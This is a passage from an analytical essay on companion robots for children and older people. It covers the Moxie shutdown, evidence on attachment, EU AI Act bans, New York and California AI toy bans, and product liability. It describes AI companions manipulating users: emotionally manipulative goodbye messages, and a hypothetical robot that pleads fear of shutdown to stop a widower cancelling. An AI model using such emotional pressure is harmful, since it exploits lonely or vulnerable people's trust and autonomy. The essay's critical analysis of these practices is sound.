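In December 2024 Embodied announced that it was closing because an investor had withdrawn. Its *Closing FAQs* warned families that Moxie would stop working, probably within days. The company offered no refunds, and families who had borrowed money to buy the robot had to ask their lender about the remaining payments. Under the terms of service, Embodied could end the service at any time without notice. If someone bought the company, users' data would go to the new owner.

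Parents posted videos of their children crying as they said goodbye. Popular Science's *I love you… goodbye* describes one video in which an owner asked Moxie, which the company was about to turn off, whether to keep it on a shelf afterwards. The owner then told it "I love you", and Moxie replied, "I love you too." Delvaux thought nobody should believe that a robot loves them.

Embodied's chief executive, Paolo Pirjanian, said that parents responded to the shutdown by proposing subscription fees "far above" anything the company had considered. Embodied hadn't asked for these offers, but a less scrupulous company could threaten to retire a robot to find out what its customers would pay.

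Embodied said in its closing notice that nobody could replicate Moxie's cloud services locally, but a few weeks later it released software that partly did so. Its *OpenMoxie Release* explained how families could run the robot without the company's servers, which would close by 30 January. Families had to install an update before then and follow a technical guide. The company referred them to a Reddit forum and a TikTok video for help. Yang, Ma and colleagues (2025) conclude in *I don't Want You to Die* that the technical barriers excluded most families.

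Cagiltay, Jonas and colleagues (2026), in *Rip Moxie*, studied Embodied's announcements and users' reactions online. They observe that companies often design a robot's first days with a family far more carefully than its last. Embodied provided a letter to help parents explain the closure to children, but parents had to do most of the emotional and technical work themselves.

It isn't known how many children were seriously distressed, or for how long. Yang and colleagues showed 72 American adults a four-minute video made from clips selected because they showed children's distress. The adults blamed the company most often, but also developers, marketers, parents and the government. One objected that Embodied had chosen to build a robot that would "more or less simulate death". The survey is useful evidence about public opinion, but it included none of the affected children.

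### Do reminders work?

Delvaux's remedy was to keep reminding people that robots are not human. No published experiment appears to have tested whether such reminders reduce attachment. The nearest evidence is a study of how a chatbot's introduction affects how much users disclose, reported in PsyPost's *Study finds users disclose more to AI chatbots introduced as human*. The effects were small, and the study tested a single introduction rather than hourly reminders.

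Linnea Laestadius and Celeste Campos-Castillo, who study how people use technology, argued in a February 2026 opinion paper that reminding people that they are talking to a chatbot might be ineffective or even harmful. They think reminders could worsen the distress of people who are already isolated, according to UW-Milwaukee's *Reminding people they're talking to chatbots may be ineffective or even harmful*. Someone who knowingly turned to a machine because no human was available learns nothing from being told that it is a machine. WUWM (2026) reports a further concern, that people may confide more when they remember that no human is listening. According to Michigan State University (2026), Laestadius and Campos-Castillo want researchers to find out how reminders affect emotional dependence and which wording works best.

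Reminders seem particularly unsuitable for the woman with the seal. She would forget most of them, and a few might upset her as if she were hearing the news for the first time. Reminding her family would be more useful, since they decide how often to visit.

### Making robots less lovable

Delvaux also wanted to avoid robots that look human, but people can become attached to robots that don't. Paro looks like a seal, and Sparrow says that AIBO's plastic body and mechanical walk made it hard to sustain the illusion that it was alive.

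Behaviour is probably a better target than appearance. *Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships* (2025) varied how strongly an AI sought a relationship with its users. The relationship-seeking AI increased every measure of attachment, including whether people wanted to discuss their problems with it between sessions. But attachment was highest when the AI was moderately relationship-seeking. A maker that toned down an extremely relationship-seeking robot to a moderate level might therefore make people more attached to it, perhaps because the extreme version had put them off.

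*A Responsive Present, a Shared Past, a Social Other* (2026), which is about teenagers and chatbots, gives more specific advice. A companion should not express jealousy, neediness or distress when someone leaves, and users should be able to delete its memories or stop using it without guilt. Robot makers could follow this advice and still make warm products, such as a cheerful toy that doesn't plead with a child at bedtime.

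However, a robot that never seems to need anyone might hold a lonely person's interest for less time. Sparrow and Sparrow argue that relationships with people and animals absorb us partly because they make demands, which is why designers gave some robot pets the ability to sulk. An undemanding robot might also do less for the woman with dementia, who may enjoy having something to look after. A whimper may be worth keeping for her, but a child who is trying to go and play with friends is better off without it.

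### Keeping the service running

The participants in Yang and colleagues' survey were almost evenly divided on whether Moxie's service should have to continue. Supporters wanted higher fees, help from the government or software that would work without the company. Opponents argued that a bankrupt company can't pay for servers, or that children would be better off with human friends.

The first objection defeats a duty that begins only when the money has run out. Finding a buyer may not help either, because a buyer may want a company's technology but not its customers. Gil (2026) reported in *Character.AI Files for Bankruptcy Weeks After Disney Hired Its Former CEO* that when the chatbot company Character.AI filed for bankruptcy in October 2026, Disney offered $20 million for a licence to some of its intellectual property. Character.AI warned that its service could still close if nobody was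 willing to run it.

Yang and colleagues suggest that regulators could instead make companies plan for closure before they sell anything, for example through insurance or money held in escrow, where their creditors can't reach it. Suppose a robot costs $799, as Moxie did, and its servers cost an illustrative $5 a month.

Cost of one more year = 12 × $5 = $60, or about 7.5 per cent of the price.

Maintaining the software would add to the cost, but a company could probably afford it if it set aside some money from every sale. Yang and colleagues also recommend that robots keep some basic functions offline, such as simple conversation and play. Popular Science doubted that this was possible for robots that rely on large AI models. It is more realistic for robots that only have to play a few games and remember a child's name.

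A guaranteed year would also address much of the worry about unhealthy attachment, because it would give families time to end the relationship gradually. *"Death" of a Chatbot* (2026), a study of online communities of AI companion users, found that people who ended the relationship themselves had a greater sense of closure, while those who thought the change was reversible got stuck trying to fix it. Embodied's families had days of notice, then a technical repair that most couldn't carry out and the hope that a buyer might appear. With a year's notice, a parent could have told a child that Moxie was retiring, reduced their time with it a little each month and let the child choose the last day.

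## Which laws protect vulnerable users from manipulative or unsafe robots?

A company could try to keep its customers by making its robot beg them to stay. In the EU, Article 5(1)(b) of the AI Act is the law that most directly targets such behaviour. It bans AI that exploits people's vulnerabilities due to age, disability or a specific social or economic situation, if this distorts their behaviour in a way that is likely to cause significant harm.

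The ban took effect on 2 February 2025. Authorities can fine companies that violate it up to €35 million or 7 per cent of their worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher (for smaller firms, whichever is lower). Unlike the duty of human oversight, the ban doesn't depend on whether an AI system is high-risk, so it can apply to a cuddly toy or a talking lamp that no independent body has to check.

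### What counts as exploiting a vulnerability

The European Commission's *EU Commission Guidelines on Prohibited AI Practices Established by the AI Act*, from February 2025, set out four conditions, all of which a practice must meet:

1. Someone puts an AI system on the market, puts it into service or uses it.
2. The system exploits a vulnerability due to age, disability or a specific social or economic situation.
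3. The exploitation has the objective or the effect of materially distorting a person's behaviour.
4. The distorted behaviour causes significant harm to that person or someone else, or is reasonably likely to.

The guidelines are not binding. According to the European Commission's *Commission publishes the Guidelines on prohibited artificial intelligence (AI) practices* (2025), only the EU's Court of Justice can interpret the ban authoritatively.

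One of the guidelines' examples is an AI toy that gives a child praise and digital rewards for increasingly risky challenges, such as climbing furniture or handling sharp objects. In the example, the toy is already on sale and exploits children's natural curiosity and desire for rewards. It could lead a child to climb a bookcase she would otherwise have left alone, and a fall could injure her badly. The authorities can act before a child is hurt, because the harm only has to be reasonably likely.

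The maker doesn't have to intend any of this, because the effect is enough. According to the guidelines, an AI system may even pursue a manipulative objective that nobody programmed. So if a robot's language model learns that sounding hurt keeps people talking, the maker can't excuse itself by saying that no engineer wrote those lines. Under the guidelines, though, it still matters whether the maker could have foreseen the harm and took reasonable steps to prevent it.

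The guidelines' example for older people is an assistive robot that forces them to do certain activities and seriously harms their mental health. This resembles what the Sharkeys called "authoritarian robotics". A robot that only suggests a walk every afternoon is well outside the ban. The guidelines refer to older people who may have reduced cognitive capacities or struggle with complex technology, not to everyone over a certain age. Poor accessibility isn't exploitation, so the ban doesn't help a blind man whose robot has only a touchscreen.

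Significant harm is probably the hardest condition to prove. The European Commission considers how severe and lasting the harm is, how many people it affects and whether small harms add up. A bruise normally doesn't count, but harm that would be minor for most adults may be significant for a child. The Commission's guidelines recommend a precautionary approach where evidence about vulnerable groups is uncertain.

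The guidelines also warn that AI that simulates human emotions can foster an unhealthy attachment in children and distort their understanding of human relationships. This is perhaps the closest an EU ban has come to addressing the Parliament's 2017 concern about emotional bonds. However, an authority would have to show that a particular toy was likely to cause serious harm. This would be much harder than proving that a toy had dared a child to climb a bookcase, because nobody has yet followed children who grew up with AI toys.

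### A robot that begs its owner not to cancel

Suppose a lonely 78-year-old widower pays €40 a month for a companion robot. When he tells the robot he wants to cancel, it says it is frightened of being switched off and asks who will wish him good night, so he keeps paying.

The company has clearly put an AI system on the market, but the robot may not exploit a vulnerability that Article 5(1)(b) covers. The guidelines exclude loneliness because anyone can be lonely. This is awkward for companion robots, since loneliness is the main reason people buy them. The man's age counts only if it makes him more susceptible, for example because mild cognitive decline keeps him from recognising a sales technique.

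The robot has probably distorted his behaviour if he would otherwise have cancelled. Some evidence suggests that such pleas work. In experiments by Julian De Freitas and colleagues (2025), adults who said goodbye to a chatbot kept chatting up to 14 times as much when it replied with an emotionally manipulative message. Ending a chat differs from cancelling a subscription, but a company could easily compare how many customers cancel with and without the plea.

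Whether the harm is significant depends on his circumstances. He loses €480 a year, which a man with a good pension might hardly notice but a poor man might need for heating. The harm could also be psychological if he becomes so dependent on the robot that he stops seeing his friends. For most customers, though, an unwanted subscription would probably not cause significant harm.

The neighbouring ban on manipulative and deceptive techniques, Article 5(1)(a), protects everyone, and under the guidelines it may cover the exploitation of loneliness. One example in the guidelines is a companion app that makes its users emotionally dependent and could contribute to suicidal behaviour. According to the Future of Privacy Forum's *Red Lines under the EU AI Act*, both bans are meant to preserve people's ability to make their own decisions. But Article 5(1)(a) also requires significant harm, and the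 technique must appreciably impair the person's ability to make an informed decision.

Ordinary consumer law may therefore help the widower more. The EU's 2005 Unfair Commercial Practices Directive bans aggressive practices that lead consumers to make decisions they would not otherwise have made, and it doesn't require significant harm. Authorities can consider whether a company exploited a misfortune serious enough to impair the customer's judgement, such as a recent bereavement. The directive also lists practices that are always unfair, including explicitly telling consumers that the trader's job or livelihood will be in jeopardy if they don't buy. This rule doesn't fit robots exactly, because they have no livelihood, but a robot that says it is afraid of being switched off uses much the same tactic.

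More specific rules may follow in a Digital Fairness Act, which the Commission scheduled for proposal in the last quarter of 2026 to address problems such as manipulative design, addictive features and subscriptions that are hard to cancel. A ban on emotional appeals during cancellation would be easier to enforce than Article 5, because an inspector could check compliance by trying to cancel.

### Reading children's faces and admitting to being a machine

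The AI Act also bans AI that infers people's emotions at work or in education, except for medical or safety reasons. The Commission interprets this as covering inferences from biometric data such as faces and voices. A classroom robot therefore can't infer from pupils' faces whether they are bored. A therapist who uses such a system with an autistic child at school might be able to rely on the medical exception.

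This ban doesn't cover homes. A toy that infers from a girl's voice that she is sad would break the law at her school but not at home. The AI Act will treat emotion recognition at home as high-risk from December 2027. A care home is a workplace, so a robot there shouldn't infer the nurses' emotions, though it can probably infer the residents'.

Since 2 August 2026, Article 50 of the AI Act has required providers to make sure people know when they are interacting with an AI system. Providers must give this information clearly by the start of the first interaction, unless it would be obvious to a reasonably well-informed and observant person. An adult can usually tell that a plastic robot is an AI system, but a three-year-old may not. Under a recital of the Act, providers should consider the needs of children and people with disabilities if the system is also intended for them.

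Article 50 doesn't require reminders, so a woman with dementia may forget being told on the first day that she is dealing with an AI. The Act also doesn't require companies to disclose that a person is controlling the robot. The owner of a home humanoid such as NEO may think the machine is folding the laundry on its own when a remote operator is steering it, and the owner might mind the operator much more than the AI.

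### Do these rules apply to robots that count as machinery?

The AI Omnibus has made it less clear whether the bans and the duty of disclosure apply to some robots. Article 2(2) of the AI Act now lists the only provisions that apply to AI classed as high-risk because it is part of a machine or another product in Section B. The list includes neither the bans (Article 5) nor the duty of disclosure (Article 50).

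Read literally, this would exempt high-risk AI in a humanoid robot from the ban on exploiting vulnerable people, but the ban would still apply to a talking lamp that isn't high-risk. A robot could therefore be exempt because it is more dangerous, and it is hard to see why anyone would want that result.

Article 2(2) can also be read more narrowly, as covering only how the requirements for high-risk AI apply to machines. Article 5 would then still apply to them, because it bans certain practices altogether. A system that breaks it may not be sold, even with the oversight and documentation required of high-risk AI. The AI Omnibus also added two bans to Article 5, one on AI that generates intimate images without consent and one on AI that generates child sexual abuse material. It would be strange for the same law to exempt some machines from Article 5. This argument is weaker for Article 50,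 which imposes an ordinary duty rather than a ban.

Article 2(2) could also apply separately to each AI system in a robot, because Article 6(1) classifies AI systems rather than whole robots. A humanoid might have one system that detects people in its path and another that talks to them. Only the first would be high-risk, so Articles 5 and 50 would still apply to the conversation, where most manipulation would take place. But this solution fails if a single model controls both speech and movement.

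The narrower reading seems better for Article 5, but a manufacturer's lawyers could use the word "only" to argue against it. The planned delegated acts for machinery probably won't solve the problem, because they can cover only health and safety. The Commission could explain its view in new guidelines, but the Court of Justice would still make the final decision. In the meantime, consumer law applies to a humanoid under either reading.

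### Toys, product safety and children's data

The EU's new Toy Safety Regulation (2025/2509) came into force on 1 January 2026, but toy makers don't have to follow most of it until 1 August 2030. It will require them to assess a toy's hazards before selling it, including any risk that a digital toy poses to children's mental health. Each toy will also need a digital product passport, which lets customs officers and inspectors look up evidence that the toy complies with the law.

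The rule on mental health is an advance, because the 2009 directive that governs toys until 2030 has no specific requirement on it. But while makers can measure the lead in a toy's paint, they have no agreed test for whether the toy makes a child too dependent on it. Unless standards bodies develop one before 2030, a maker may just write that it considered the risk and found it acceptable.

Connected toys must also comply with the Cyber Resilience Act, the EU's security law for digital products, which applies fully from 11 December 2027. It sets stricter assessment rules for internet-connected toys that talk, film or track a child's location. These rules should make it harder for a stranger to speak to a child through a toy, but the Act doesn't cover what the toy itself says.

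The General Product Safety Regulation, which has applied since December 2024, covers consumer products and risks that more specific EU laws don't. Companies must consider the risks to children, older people and people with disabilities, and whether the product can learn and change. The regulation could help protect the owner of a home humanoid that falls outside the Machinery Regulation because it counts as a household appliance. But it sets general duties and doesn't require an emergency stop.

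Under EU data protection law, an online service that relies on consent to process a child's data needs a parent to give or authorise that consent until the child is 16, though member states can lower the age to as little as 13. In the United States, federal law requires parental consent to collect data online from children under 13. Because these rules leave consent to parents, they protect a child from the company but not from a parent who reads the child's conversations.

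Regulators can act quickly when an older law fits. On 17 February 2017, the day after the European Parliament passed its resolution on robotics, Germany's network regulator, the Bundesnetzagentur, banned a talking doll called Cayla as an illegal listening device because the doll could secretly transmit what children said. The agency now also gives information on the AI Act, and its *Prohibited practices* includes a toy that encourages risky challenges among its examples.

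### New York and California

Two American states have gone further than the EU and will stop sales of many AI toys. New York's governor, Kathy Hochul, signed a five-year ban on 24 November 2026. *Sale of AI-enabled children's toys to be banned in NY* (Hughes, 2026) pointed out that the ban comes too late for the Christmas season. California's governor had approved a similar law on 10 September. In early December, *When a toy becomes a friend* (Belsky, 2026) described California's pause as still to come. The law doesn't specify a start date, but new Californian laws normally take effect on the following 1 January.

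The table is based on the text of both laws, in the New York State Senate's *An Act to amend the general business law* (2026) and GovBuddy's *SB 867* (2026), and on the other laws they refer to.

| | New York | California |
|---|---|---|
| Toys covered | Toys for children aged 12 or under that contain an "AI companion" | Physical products for play by children under 16 that contain a "companion chatbot" |
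| Banned activities | Making, exchanging, distributing or selling them, or holding them for sale | Making, exchanging or selling them, offering them to shops, or possessing them in order to sell or exchange them |
| Start | 90th day after signing, which is 22 February 2027 | 1 January 2027 |
| End | Five years later, in February 2032 | 1 January 2031 |
| Who can sue | The state's attorney general | Anyone who suffers an injury because of a violation |
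| Financial consequences | Up to $15,000 a day for each violation | The person's actual losses or $1,000 per violation, whichever is greater, plus legal costs |

New York's law looks easier to enforce than California's. New York's attorney general doesn't have to prove that a toy has injured anyone, whereas a Californian family has to show some injury. Californian families may also be reluctant to go to court for $1,000, although they can recover their lawyers' fees. But New York's enforcement clause refers to an "operator", meaning someone who operates or provides the AI companion in a toy, and it is unclear whether that includes a shop that only sells the toy.

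California's bill once covered toys for anyone under 18, but legislators lowered the age to 16, as the versions in CalMatters' *SB 867* (2026) show. Shops wanted to be liable only if they knowingly sold a banned toy, according to the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 867* (2026). The final text doesn't include that protection.

Both laws may exclude toys that don't remember earlier conversations. California defines a companion chatbot partly by its ability "to sustain a relationship across multiple interactions". New York's definition of an AI companion covers systems that simulate a sustained human relationship by remembering earlier interactions, asking unprompted questions about feelings and keeping up a personal dialogue, according to the Business Council of New York State's *S.9051 (Gonzalez) / A.10379A (Bores)*. A maker might therefore avoid the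 bans by removing its toy's memory. That could reduce attachment, but the toy could still give a child dangerous information, such as where to find knives.

Neither law makes families give up toys they already own, and neither protects older people. Both bans cover only children's toys, so a companion robot for a widow with dementia may still plead, remember and ask about her feelings.

### Should AI toys be banned?

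Supporters of a pause argue that companies are selling toys that nobody has properly tested. The American Academy of Pediatrics in California told legislators that young children learn social skills from trusted adults, other children and imaginative play, and that they should not be "the testing ground" for AI companions. The California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection also quotes Children Now, the advocacy group that sponsored the bill, as saying that a pause would give experts time to develop safety standards.

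Timing strengthens this argument. A company that can't sell a toy in 2027 can sell a better one in 2031, but a child who is three when California's pause begins will be seven when it ends. She can't repeat those years if a toy harms her development or if she misses a benefit, so this argument supports a pause only if serious harm is more likely or more important than the lost benefit. That assumption seems reasonable for three-year-olds. The best evidence of benefits comes from supervised lessons and therapy with robots, not from talking toys at home, and most families have other ways to help a child learn to speak.

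The case for a pause is weaker for a child of 14, whom California's law also covers. Older children are better at recognising when a toy is wrong, and some might gain from practising a language with it. The Reason Foundation, an American free-market think tank, feared that an earlier version of the bill would cover tutoring tools with playful designs. Its *California Senate Bill 867 would ban all toys that include companion chatbots* (2026) also argues that a ban gives makers no reason to compete on safety, because even the safest toy would be illegal.

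Sameer Hinduja, who studies how young people use technology, makes a similar objection in *Banning AI Toys for Four Years Won't Make Kids Safer* (2026). Hinduja imagines one toy that has parental controls and deletes its recordings after 90 days, and another with neither safeguard. The law bans both. Hinduja also points out that FoloToy fixed its teddy bear, Kumma, within weeks of bad publicity, without a ban. This shows that public testing can work, but not that it is enough, since Alilo's rabbit failed two years in a row and children were using both the rabbit and Kumma before anyone tested them.

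Another objection is that a ban covers toys but not phones. In a national survey that Hinduja co-wrote, three in five American teenagers had used a conversational chatbot, and nearly half of those users reported at least one harmful experience. This objection has weakened since August. In September, California passed further laws to protect children online, including limits on chatbot sessions (Lecher, 2026, *California enacts laws restricting chatbots and banning teens from ‘addictive’ social media*). In October, New York required companies to block harmful features for users under 18, including chatbots that pretend to be a friend (Yanes, 2026, *New law signed by Hochul bans AI chatbots pretending to be human*).

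Both states still ban chatbots in toys but only restrict them on phones. The stricter rule for toys can make sense for small children, who often have toys long before they have phones. Hinduja replies that children have always loved teddy bears and that the real problem is what an AI toy says, which lawmakers could regulate directly. This is partly right, but an AI toy, unlike an ordinary teddy bear, can ask a child to stay when she wants to go and play with her friends, so what it says may affect how attached she becomes.

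Families may also buy the toys elsewhere. The bans cover sales, not ownership, so a parent in New York could buy one in New Jersey. The Reason Foundation adds that foreign companies will keep developing AI toys whatever California does. But a ban can be useful without stopping every purchase, because many parents buy whatever is on the shelf or comes up first online and would probably choose something else if the AI toys weren't there.

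The most serious objection is that researchers may learn nothing from a pause. Hinduja argues that they need to study AI toys in homes, because an afternoon in a laboratory can't show how a year of use affects a child. They could still do this in other states or in Europe, but in New York they might have trouble giving toys to families even for a careful study, because the law bans distributing them and has no exception for research.

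New York's original bill would have required government agencies to study the risks. The New York State Senate's *Sen. Gounardes’ Moratorium on AI Chatbot Toys Passes State Senate* describes a task force that would do this during the pause, and the bill's sponsor, Andrew Gounardes, gave such research as a reason for the pause. But the signed law doesn't require a study or specify how a toy could return to the shops. California's law doesn't either. New York will allow AI toys again in February 2032, whether or not anyone has found out if they are safe. It would have been better to let researchers lend toys to volunteer families under supervision, and to lift the ban for any toy that passed an agreed test.

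## Who pays when a robot harms a vulnerable person?

In the EU, a person hurt by a robot will usually have the best claim against its maker, under the European Parliament and Council's *Directive on liability for defective products* (2024), known as the new Product Liability Directive. A maker must pay for the harm its defective product causes, even if the maker took every reasonable care. The directive covers products that companies put on the market from 9 December 2026, a date corrected by the Official Journal of the European Union's *Corrigendum to Directive (EU) 2024/2853* (2026). Depending on national law, the injured person may also have a claim against whoever was supposed to supervise the robot.

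### Insurance, a fund and electronic persons

In 2017 the European Parliament doubted that the product liability rules then in force, from 1985, were adequate for robots that learn. It asked the European Commission to consider compulsory insurance, as for cars, and a fund for victims of uninsured robots. It also asked the Commission to consider limiting the liability of makers, programmers, owners and users who paid into a fund. Parliament suggested that, in the long run, the most sophisticated robots might be given the legal status of "electronic persons" responsible for making good any damage they cause.

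Mady Delvaux, who drafted the resolution, compared the status of electronic person to that of companies and said it was "not for tomorrow", according to EU Reporter. Unlike a company, however, a robot would have no earnings, only the money somebody set aside for it. An electronic person would therefore have been much like an insurance policy with a payout limit.

Nevejans (2016), in *European Civil Law Rules in Robotics*, a study for the European Parliament's Legal Affairs Committee, had already rejected the idea of making robots legal persons. Nevejans argued that if a human acts on the robot's behalf, as directors do for a company, legal personhood adds nothing. If no human does, a machine without consciousness or will would have to act for itself in law, which Nevejans thought impossible. In Nevejans's view, insurance, perhaps with a fund, would compensate victims far better.

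In March 2018 Nevejans wrote an open letter to the Commission against electronic personhood, according to the RENFORCE Blog (2018). More than 150 experts backed the letter, which called the idea "ideological and nonsensical and non-pragmatic", Euronews (2018) reported. The Irish Times' *Robotics experts tell EU to stop relying on science fiction* describes the practical danger that responsibility would shift from the owner or manufacturer to the robot. The Commission never proposed electronic personhood, compulsory insurance or a fund for robots.

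A less famous change to the resolution proved more lasting. The 2016 draft, which Nevejans quotes, said that the more a robot could learn, the less responsible other parties should be. The adopted resolution reversed this and made the robot's trainer more responsible. Similarly, under the new directive, a company that designs a product able to develop unexpected behaviour remains liable if that behaviour causes harm. The maker of Matthias's galloping robot dog would probably have to compensate the injured child even if nobody deserved blame, though the philosophical responsibility gap would remain.

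### Control that continues after the sale

Software now counts as a product, whether it runs inside the robot or on a remote server. If defective software from another company makes a robot dangerous, the victim can claim full compensation from either the robot's maker or the software company. Volunteers who write free software outside a business are exempt, but a robot maker that uses their code is liable for its defects.

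Under the 1985 rules, a maker could escape liability by showing that a defect had probably arisen after the sale. This made sense for a kettle, which its maker can't alter after selling it, but a robot's maker can change how the robot grips people by updating its software remotely. The European Parliament and Council therefore made companies liable for defects that arise while the product is still within the "manufacturer's control". This control lasts as long as the maker can supply updates, itself or through another company. During that time, the maker is liable for defects due to the product's software, its connected services or a lack of updates needed for safety.

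Under the directive, the maker has control of a robot because it can change the software, even if it doesn't know what that robot is doing at a given moment and can't stop it. A carer supervising the robot with a stop button doesn't have this kind of control.

### A fall after an overnight update

Suppose an 81-year-old woman buys a new robot in 2027 that is designed to help people out of bed. It lifts her safely for 200 mornings. Then the maker installs an update overnight, and in the morning the robot loosens its grip halfway to her chair. She breaks her hip. A carer from a home-care company was supposed to stand beside her with a stop button but was in the kitchen. In this example, the woman's losses come to €60,000.

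To claim from the maker, she must prove that she suffered damage, that the robot was defective and that the defect caused the damage. Hospital records will prove the first. The second would be very hard without help, since she can't explain why the robot's software let go of her. The directive helps her in several ways:

- **Obvious malfunction.** The court must presume a defect if an obvious malfunction caused the injury in ordinary use. Dropping someone during a routine lift looks like one, although the maker may reply that she twisted out of the robot's grip.
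- **Disclosure of evidence.** If her claim is plausible, the court can order the maker to disclose relevant evidence, such as the robot's records and its tests of the update. Two hundred safe lifts and then a fall straight after an update should make it plausible. If the maker doesn't comply, the court must presume a defect.
- **Broken safety rules.** The court must also presume a defect if the robot violated a mandatory safety requirement meant to prevent such injuries. This includes failing to keep a log that the law requires.
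- **Excessive difficulty.** If the case is still too complex for her to prove, she only has to show that a defect is likely.

The maker can try to rebut any of these presumptions. Disclosure may help the claimant most, because the Machinery Regulation gives only the authorities access to the robot's safety records. The court must protect trade secrets, but it can require the maker to present the evidence in a form the claimant can understand.

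Once an older woman has established that a robot was defective, the court must presume that the defect caused her injury if such defects typically cause that kind of injury. A robot that loses its grip on her could easily break her hip, so causation should be simple to establish.

The maker's remaining defences look weak. It can't defend itself by saying the defect arose after the sale, because it supplied the update. It could argue that nobody could have discovered the defect with the scientific knowledge of the time, but a few test lifts would probably have revealed a loose grip. Finland doesn't allow this second defence, according to Reed Smith's *EU Product Liability Directive* (2026).

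The maker can't pay her less because the carer was in the kitchen, either. Under Article 13, a third party's mistake doesn't reduce what the maker owes the victim. But the victim's own fault can, and so can the fault of anyone for whom she is responsible. This could be a problem for disabled people who employ their own assistants, because a maker might argue that they are responsible for an assistant's carelessness. If a court accepted this and reduced the compensation by 20 per cent, the woman would receive:

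0.80 × €60,000 = €48,000.

If the carer worked for an agency, she would receive the full €60,000 for the same accident.

If her robot had gone on the market in 2025, the old rules would normally apply. But a substantial modification made after the new rules start to apply could bring the robot under them (Jones Day, *The Revised EU Product Liability Directive*, 2026). A small change to its grip probably wouldn't be substantial, but an update that enabled a cleaning robot to lift people probably would be.

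Her country must also have put the directive into national law, because people normally can't sue a company under a directive alone. According to Reed Smith, only Hungary, Croatia and Lithuania had finished doing this by late summer 2026. Januschewsky (2026) reported in *Neue Produkthaftung* that Austria's government had still not sent a bill to parliament five days before the deadline.

Even a strong claim is worth little if the maker has gone out of business, as Moxie's did. If the maker is outside the EU, she can claim from the importer or the maker's authorised representative. Otherwise, the directive allows but doesn't require countries to set up compensation schemes for people whom an insolvent company can't pay. Compulsory insurance would have protected her better, and it may be the 2017 proposal most worth reviving.

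### Safe enough for whom?

A product is defective if it lacks the safety that the law requires or that the public is entitled to expect. Courts must consider the specific needs of the people the product is intended for. The lifting robot was sold to people who have trouble getting out of bed, many of whom have fragile bones, so the public is entitled to expect a secure grip and a gentle lift. Its maker can't argue that a healthy 30-year-old would only have been bruised. But the standard isn't tailored to each person. If a user has a rare condition that makes her bones break under even a gentle grip, the robot may not be defective.

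Advertising a humanoid only as a housekeeper would not necessarily free its maker from this higher standard, because courts must also consider how people can reasonably be expected to use the product. If the advertisements show the humanoid steadying a grandmother on the stairs, the maker should expect customers to use it that way. Foreseeable use also includes some misuse, such as the predictable behaviour of children, so a toy robot that is safe only if toddlers never pull its arm is probably defective.

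Warnings can't make an otherwise defective product safe. This is especially important for people with dementia, who may forget a warning before they need it.

If a product is meant to prevent harm, courts must consider whether it failed to do so. A robot that fails to detect a fall could therefore be defective even though it did not cause it. But if the maker clearly stated that the robot detects only 90 per cent of falls, one missed fall might not be enough to prove a defect.

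### If she is terrified but has no fracture

Suppose instead that the robot freezes and holds the woman in the air for 20 minutes. She has no physical injury, but afterwards she can't sleep and screams whenever anyone tries to lift her.

The directive covers psychological harm only if it is medically recognised. According to its recitals, a doctor must have certified that the harm affects the victim's general health and could require treatment. Post-traumatic stress disorder would probably qualify, but humiliation or a few nights of poor sleep would not. Without a diagnosis, a person whom a robot frightened but did not physically injure can't get compensation from the maker under the directive, though national law might offer another route. If the robot had also broken her hip, she could have claimed for her fear as part of her pain and suffering, as far as national law allows.

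Causation would also be harder to prove. A fall often breaks bones, but a court may be less willing to presume that 20 minutes in the air caused a lasting illness. If she has dementia, her doctor might attribute her screaming to the dementia. Her carer's notes from before and after the incident could then be her best evidence.

The directive doesn't cover most of the harm people suffer when they lose a companion robot. A child who grieves for one usually has no recognised illness, and a robot that stops talking isn't normally unsafe. The directive doesn't cover the price of the robot either. An invasion of privacy isn't enough for a claim under the directive, although data protection law may allow one. The directive does cover the destruction of personal data. If a defect deleted a widow's recordings of her husband, she could claim the cost of restoring them, but she might get nothing for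 their sentimental value.

### What the care company owes

The directive leaves claims based on carelessness to national law. In general, the woman with the broken hip would have to prove that the carer or the care company failed to take reasonable care and that this caused her injury.

A carer's absence contributes to a fall only if she could have prevented it by being there, even if it seems careless of her to have left a frail woman alone with a robot when her job was to stand beside her. The carer could probably have prevented the fall if the robot sounded an alarm for ten seconds before letting go, but not if it let go within half a second, which is too little time to press the button.

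The company may be at fault even if the carer is not. It may have told her to make breakfast during the lift, never shown her how the button works, or let the robot lift a client straight after an update without testing the robot first. Some countries make it easier to claim compensation. In France, for example, whoever has the use, direction and control of an object can be liable for harm it causes even if they were not careless.

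If both companies are liable, the woman can't collect the money twice. A maker that has paid her may be able to recover part of it from the care company under national law. If a court set the care company's share at 30 per cent, it would owe the maker:

0.30 × €60,000 = €18,000.

The AI Liability Directive, proposed in 2022, might have made her claim against the care company easier. It would have reduced the evidence victims needed, let courts request evidence from AI providers and presumed causation under certain conditions, according to Digital Policy Alert's *European Commission officially withdrew proposal for a Directive*. But in February 2025 the Commission announced that it would withdraw the proposal because it saw "no foreseeable agreement", and it did so that October. Verfassungsblog's *Anatomy of a Fall* (2025) notes that the announcement followed American criticism of EU regulation,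 but the proposal was already in trouble. The Parliament's consumer protection committee, for example, had called it premature and unnecessary, according to the European Parliament's *AI liability directive*.

The idea is under discussion again. In October 2026, Jahangir (2026), in *Is Europe Ready for Advanced AI?*, interviewed Brando Benifei, an Italian member of the Parliament, about the gaps the withdrawal had left. The Parliament's centrist groups are divided over new liability rules, according to Stanciuc (2026), in *Von der Leyen’s centrist allies clash over AI liability rules*. For now, EU law helps the woman when she sues the maker, but she has to rely on national rules of evidence when she sues the care company.

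### When the nearest person takes the blame

The carer may get most of the blame for the fall, even if the maker pays for it. In *Moral Crumple Zones*, Elish (2019) compares people in the carer's position to the part of a car that crumples in a crash to protect the driver. The nearest human takes the blame for a system they could barely control, which protects the technology's reputation.

One of Elish's examples is Air France Flight 447, which crashed into the Atlantic in 2009, killing all 228 people on board. Ice blocked the aircraft's speed sensors, the autopilot disconnected, and the pilots raised the nose until the wings lost lift. The stall warning stopped when the angle became extreme and came back whenever a pilot began to lower the nose. American news reports focused on the pilots' mistakes.

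AFP's *Air France, Airbus convicted of manslaughter in 2009 Paris-Rio crash* (2026) reported that a Paris appeals court convicted both companies of manslaughter in May 2026 and held them "solely and entirely responsible" for the crash. Prosecutors had pointed to poor training and a failure to follow up earlier sensor faults, according to Insurance Journal's *Airbus, Air France Found Guilty of Manslaughter Over 2009 Atlantic Crash* (2026). Both companies said they would appeal. The president of the victims' association said the verdict had "rehabilitated" the pilots, but it came 17 years after the crash, and a carer who loses her job after one fall is unlikely to have anyone fighting for her for that long.

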